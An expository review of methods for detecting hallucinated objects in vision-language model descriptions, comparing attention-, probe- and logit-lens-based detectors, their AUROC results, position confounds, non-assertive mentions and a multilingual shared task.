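Detectors can find many of the absent objects that a model names, at least in descriptions like those they were developed on. *HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 93.5% on descriptions of MS-COCO photographs, where 50% is chance. But some of this success comes from a word's position in the description rather than from the image, and other detectors lose several points on a different dataset.

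Most recent detectors use the model's attention weights, internal vectors or word probabilities to score how likely each named object is to be absent from the image, so they can't check a commercial system that returns only text. Researchers usually take the labels for training and testing from CHAIR.

### Measuring a detector with AUROC

Suppose a model describes the laid table and names five objects, two of which are absent. A detector gives them these scores:

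| Object | In the image? | Score for absence |
|---|---|---|
| Dining table | yes | 0.05 |
| Bowl | yes | 0.10 |
| Spoon | yes | 0.45 |
| Fork | no | 0.40 |
| Bottle | no | 0.80 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated object has a higher score than a randomly chosen real one:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{hallucinated}} > s_{\text{real}})$$

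Pairing each of the two hallucinated objects with each of the three real ones gives six pairs. The detector orders five of them correctly and reverses only the fork and the spoon, so its AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. A tied pair would count as half correct.

Accuracy is less informative than AUROC because most named objects are real. If 85% of them are, a detector that never flags anything is 85% accurate, but its AUROC is 50%. But AUROC measures only the order of the scores. Flagging objects also requires a threshold, and one that suits clear photographs may be wrong for blurred ones even if the order stays the same.

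### What detectors measure

GLSim, a detector from 2025, compares the vector for an object's word with the vectors for parts of the image. It first uses the logit lens to find the $K$ image patches that decode most strongly to the word. Lai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Lens Score*, give this part of its score as

$$S_{\text{local}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\cos(h_o, v_k)$$

where $h_o$ is the vector for the object's word and $v_k$ the vector for a patch. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so a low score suggests that the object is absent. GLSim combines this with a comparison that uses summaries of the whole image and the prompt. Patches alone can mislead, because a spoon and a knife may both look like a piece of silver metal.

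Lai and colleagues use the words of the instruction instead. Because the request "Please describe the image in detail" comes after the image, the vectors for its words contain information from the whole picture. The researchers apply the logit lens to these vectors and take the highest probability that any instruction token gives to the object's word. With LLaVA-1.5-7B on MS-COCO, this probability alone gave an AUROC of 80.4%, compared with 74.2% for the patch similarity. Their full score multiplies the two and adds a measure of how closely the object's vector matches the instruction tokens that support it best. It reached 86.9% without training and took about 0.1 seconds per description.

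Other detectors use attention. Song, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy*, expect attention to concentrate on one kind of region when an object is real and to scatter when it is not. A separate segmentation model first divides the picture into a set of classes $C$, such as sofa, dog and wall. If $p(c)$ is the share of image attention that falls on class $c$, the entropy is

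$$\mathrm{SAE} = -\frac{1}{\log |C|}\sum_{c \in C} p(c)\log p(c)$$

SAE is 0 when all the attention falls on one class and 1 when it is spread evenly. Without grouping patches by class, attention to one large sofa would seem scattered because the sofa covers many patches. The final score multiplies $1 - \mathrm{SAE}$ by the total attention to the image. On 1,000 MS-COCO photographs, its AUROC was 76.6% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, against 74.9% for a method based on the amount of image attention, so the entropy seems to add little. None of the six alternatives that Song and colleagues tested directly checks whether the segmentation model found the named object, which would be a useful comparison.

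Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts*, measure how attention moves from one layer to the next. Their method, CADMP, computes

$$K_i = \sum_x p_i(x)\log\frac{p_i(x)}{p_{i-1}(x)}$$

where $p_i(x)$ is the share of image attention on patch $x$ in layer $i$. With only two patches, a change from 80% and 20% to 20% and 80% gives a drift of 0.83, and no change gives 0. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, hallucinated objects had more drift than real ones, particularly in layers 8 to 16.

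CADMP also greys out the 30% of the image that received the most attention just before the largest drift, and measures how much less probable the object's word becomes. A small trained network combines all these numbers. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on MS-COCO descriptions, the combination had an AUROC of 87.4%, compared with 85.7% for the drift alone and 72.8% for the masking alone.

The masking step assumes that hiding the evidence affects real objects more than hallucinated ones. *Hallucinatory Image Tokens* uses nearly the opposite rule. It removes a few of the image tokens that receive the most attention and counts an object as hallucinated if the description no longer mentions that object. Both rules can work because removing a few tokens may erase a misleading patch but leave most of a real object visible, while greying out a third of the picture hides real objects too. Still, many hallucinations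 depend on something in the image, which may be why masking alone is a weak signal in CADMP.

HaloProbe is a probe, a small network trained to recognise hallucinations from a model's internal state. For each object word, it takes 4,102 numbers as input. Almost all describe the attention in LLaVA-1.5-7B's 1,024 attention heads, and the rest describe the model's confidence, the word's position and how often the description has mentioned the object. HaloProbe's accuracy was 90.0%, but a detector that flagged nothing would score about 84.6%. The published precision and recall imply that HaloProbe catches roughly 60% of hallucinated objects and wrongly flags about 4% of real ones.

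The table gives the AUROC of these detectors on MS-COCO descriptions, in percent.

| Detector | Trained on labels? | LLaVA-1.5-7B | A newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLSim, tested by Lai and colleagues | no | 83.2 | 73.3 (Qwen3-VL-8B) |
| GLSim, tested by Wen and colleagues | no | 52.9 | 68.3 (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) |
| Instruction Lens Score | no | 86.9 | 81.0 (Qwen3-VL-8B) |
| Segmentation-based attention entropy | no | 76.6 | n/a |
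| CADMP | yes | 87.4 | 82.6 (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) |
| HaloProbe | yes | 93.5 | n/a |

These figures are a poor basis for ranking the detectors. GLSim's two results for the same model differ by 30 points, perhaps because they depend on which two layers are chosen for comparing vectors. Zohrabi and colleagues took their competitors' results from other papers, and some of those results came from 200 images selected to provoke hallucinations.

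### Late words and the position shortcut

Hallucinated objects tend to appear late in a description, when attention to the image has already faded. A detector based on attention may therefore mostly measure position. In this invented example, attention is in arbitrary units:

| | Early words | Late words | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real objects | 10 (80% of them) | 4 (20%) | 8.8 |
| Hallucinated objects | 11 (20% of them) | 5 (80%) | 6.2 |

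Hallucinated objects receive more attention than real ones both early and late in a response. They still receive less on average, because most of them appear late, when attention is lower. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox.

Zohrabi and colleagues found this pattern in LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions of 5,000 MS-COCO photographs. At most positions in the descriptions, hallucinated objects received at least as much image attention as real ones, yet real objects had a higher overall average. They measured attention in layers 5 to 18, the same layers in which *AdaIAT* found more attention for real objects, so position may explain part of *AdaIAT*'s result.

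Repetition has a similar effect. Descriptions repeat real objects more often than hallucinated ones, and first mentions receive more attention than later ones. When the researchers compared only first mentions at the same position, the difference between real and hallucinated objects largely disappeared.

Where an object is mentioned in a description is a strong clue by itself. Hsu, Kirtane and Huang (2026) found in *Not Every Mention Is a Claim* that position gives an AUROC of 81% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 67% to 72% for four newer models. For LLaVA, counting words would therefore do better than attention entropy did in a separate test, although the photographs and the lengths of the descriptions differ.

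When real and hallucinated objects were compared at matching positions, PAS, a detector based on attention to the text already written, fell to chance in all five models. Two detectors based on attention to the image, SVAR and VADE, fell to chance for LLaVA. A probe trained on the model's internal vectors still reached 76% to 89%, so it had learned more than position. The comparison did not include attention entropy, CADMP, Instruction Lens Score or HaloProbe.

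### Separating position from other evidence

Zohrabi and colleagues designed HaloProbe to keep the probe from relying mainly on position. They train two networks. The first uses all the features, but they repeat training examples until half of the objects at each position and repetition count are hallucinated. Position then no longer predicts whether an object is hallucinated, so the network has to use the internal signals. The second uses only position and repetition count, in their natural proportions.

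If $f$ is the first network's probability that an object is real and $g$ the second's, the combined probability is

$$P(\text{real}) = \frac{fg}{fg + (1-f)(1-g)}$$

This is Bayes' rule again, where $g$ gives the prior odds and $f$ gives the likelihood ratio. Suppose the internal signals suggest hallucination, with $f = 0.3$. An early word might have $g = 0.95$, which makes the probability that the object is real 89%. For a late word with $g = 0.6$, the probability is 39%, so the detector flags the object.

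A test of the two approaches reversed the usual pattern by taking hallucinated words from positions 10 to 30 and real words from positions 110 to 130. An ordinary probe, trained on the natural mix of examples, averaged 52.7% accuracy, close to guessing, while the factorised method reached 62.3%. The factorised method still made mistakes on more than a third of these examples, compared with a tenth of ordinary ones. Some of these errors may come from $g$, which favours the wrong answer whenever the usual pattern reverses.

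Few real datasets would reverse the pattern so completely. In a milder test, the researchers only made position uninformative. The table lists accuracy and then AUROC, both in percent, for the first network alone, with and without the balanced training.

| Training | Natural test data | Position made uninformative |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.8 / 92.2 | 72.5 / 87.6 |
| Balanced | 87.2 / 92.3 | 77.6 / 87.7 |

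AUROC falls by less than five points, so most of the network's ability to rank objects comes from something other than position. The two kinds of training also give almost the same AUROC. Balanced training seems to help mainly by moving scores to the correct side of the threshold, which affects accuracy but not AUROC.

An object's position in the text helps a detector spot hallucinations when new descriptions resemble those used for training. Zohrabi and colleagues had GPT-5 delete the objects their detector flagged in LLaVA-1.5's descriptions. The share of descriptions with a hallucinated object fell from 51.6% to 17.6%, and the F1 score for named objects stayed at about 75%. When the detector didn't use position and repetition, the share fell only to 37.4%, so much of the benefit depends on clues unrelated to the image. CHAIR also provided the training labels and the final score, so a detector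 that had learned CHAIR's mistakes would look better than it is.

The researchers also adapted HaloProbe to POPE, replacing the model's answer with the detector's judgement. On MS-COCO photographs, accuracy rose from 86.8% to 90.7% because the detector recovered objects the model had missed. The false positive rate, calculated from the published precision and recall, also rose, from about 5.0% to 6.6%. On the A-OKVQA and GQA versions of POPE, it fell by about three percentage points.

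### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Wen and colleagues trained CADMP on POPE and tested it on Pascal VOC, another set of labelled photographs, and also did the reverse. In the table, the first figure is the AUROC when training and test data come from the same dataset, and the second is when they come from different ones. DHCP is another trained detector based on attention. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next words, and needs no training.

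| Model | Test data | CADMP | DHCP | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | VOC | 94.9 → 86.7 | 92.2 → 77.8 | 85.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | POPE | 81.4 → 74.8 | 60.7 → 65.9 | 81.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | VOC | 92.1 → 87.6 | 91.2 → 73.1 | 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | POPE | 82.5 → 74.4 | 74.7 → 71.2 | 80.8 |
| InternVL-2.5-4B | VOC | 92.8 → 82.6 | 78.8 → 78.9 | 89.9 |
| InternVL-2.5-4B | POPE | 81.1 → 75.5 | 72.2 → 71.8 | 83.2 |

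Wen and colleagues conclude that CADMP transfers better than DHCP because it scores higher in all six cases. However, CADMP loses more on average, 7.2 points compared with 5.2 for DHCP, so it is the better detector on unfamiliar data mostly because its scores were higher at the start. DHCP's smaller losses are not much of an advantage, since several of its scores were already low.

Plain entropy beats the transferred CADMP in five of the six cases. It also does better with Qwen2.5-VL-7B on AMBER's questions about objects, scoring 86.9% against 73.2% for CADMP trained on POPE. Entropy may therefore be the safer choice on this kind of test for someone without labelled examples from the new data. Entropy does much worse on free descriptions, where its AUROC was 72.6% for LLaVA and 65.4% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

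A detector that needs no training can also lose performance on new data. Lai and colleagues tested Instruction Lens Score on Objects365, which labels 365 types of object, compared with 80 in MS-COCO. Its AUROC was 3 to 11 points lower than on MS-COCO for all five models, and fell from 86.9% to 76.3% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The objects in Objects365 may be harder to tell apart, so the drop doesn't isolate the effect of unfamiliar images.

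A detector could also mistake real objects for hallucinations in unusual scenes. Hsu and colleagues trained a probe on a language model that received only the text of each description, not the image. The probe separated hallucinated from real objects with an AUROC of 81% to 88%. A detector that relies on clues in the text would probably flag a real hair drier on a dining table.

These transfer tests don't change image quality. Fog might scatter the model's attention for both real and hallucinated objects, so a detector with a fixed threshold could flag far more real objects as hallucinated even if its AUROC stayed the same. A test on corrupted photographs should therefore keep the threshold chosen on clean images.

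### Naming an object without claiming it is there

CHAIR treats every named object as a claim that the object is in the image. Hsu and colleagues show that this is often wrong. They describe four kinds of mention that make no such claim:

- hedged, as in "possibly a remote control"
- depictive, as in "a painting of a ship"
- purpose, as in "a bench for people to sit on"
- negation, as in "no cars are visible"

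Their benchmark, NAME-Bench, contains 25,497 object mentions from descriptions written by five models. GPT-4o decided from the text alone whether each mention was a claim, and MS-COCO labels showed whether the object was present. Two people checked 250 mentions and agreed with GPT-4o about 91% of the time.

Only 1.3% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's mentions were not claims, compared with 4% to 5% for the four newer models. The newer models also hallucinate much less, so these mentions make up 28% to 37% of the objects that CHAIR counts as hallucinated in their output, compared with only about 2% for LLaVA. CHAIR therefore understates how much the newer models have improved. *THRONE*'s language-model judge handles negation well but counts 58% to 66% of depictive mentions as hallucinations.

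Detectors also wrongly flag mentions that do not claim an object is present. Hsu and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 10% of real, asserted objects. At that threshold, the detectors flagged between 14% and 80% of these mentions. SVAR flagged almost every negation, such as a statement that there was no car, presumably because the image contained no car to attract attention. Deleting the flagged words would damage a correct description.

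Adding such mentions to the training data as examples of acceptable text reduces how often the probes flag them. For LLaVA, about 100 examples reduced the share of these mentions flagged by five trained probes to between 4% and 6%. The newer models needed five to ten times as much data for a similar improvement, and the probes then caught fewer hallucinations. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share of hallucinations that one probe caught fell from 64% to 51%.

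Hedges are the hardest kind to correct, and it is debatable whether they should count as errors. In the newer models, a probe flagged 73% to 83% of hedged objects that were absent, but only 43% to 47% of those that were present. So it was partly detecting real absence, and a reader might welcome a warning about "possibly a bird" when there is no bird. But the problem extends beyond hedges. Probes retrained with hedges treated as claims still flagged 29% to 58% of the other mentions in these models.

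### A shared test in four languages

*Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 27 teams tested detectors on the same data. Each system received an image, a prompt and a response, and had to mark the exact characters that were hallucinated, estimate a probability for each and name the type of error. The types included invented content, wrong descriptions, misread text and wrong counts, so the task covered much more than mentions of objects that weren't in the image.

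The data consist of 20,000 responses in Chinese, English, French and Italian. Many of the images and questions are difficult by design. Some questions assume something false about the image, and some images show objects with unusual properties, such as a three-legged cat.

One measure was intersection over union, which divides the number of characters marked by both the system and the annotators by the number marked by either. If the annotators mark 12 characters and the system marks 9 of those plus 6 others, the result is 9/18, or 0.5. The best average across the four languages was 0.51. The best correlation between the systems' probabilities and the annotators' judgements was 0.58, or 0.46 when the systems also had to name the type of error. The best systems scored 30 to 40 points above the baselines, one of which used the method of Nath and colleagues. These results can't be compared directly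 with an AUROC, but they show that identifying exactly which words are wrong remains difficult.

Five models generated most of the responses, and people wrote the other 1,600 with deliberate errors. The organisers put the human-written responses only in the test set, so a detector can't do well on them just by learning patterns in the output of the models that produced its training data.
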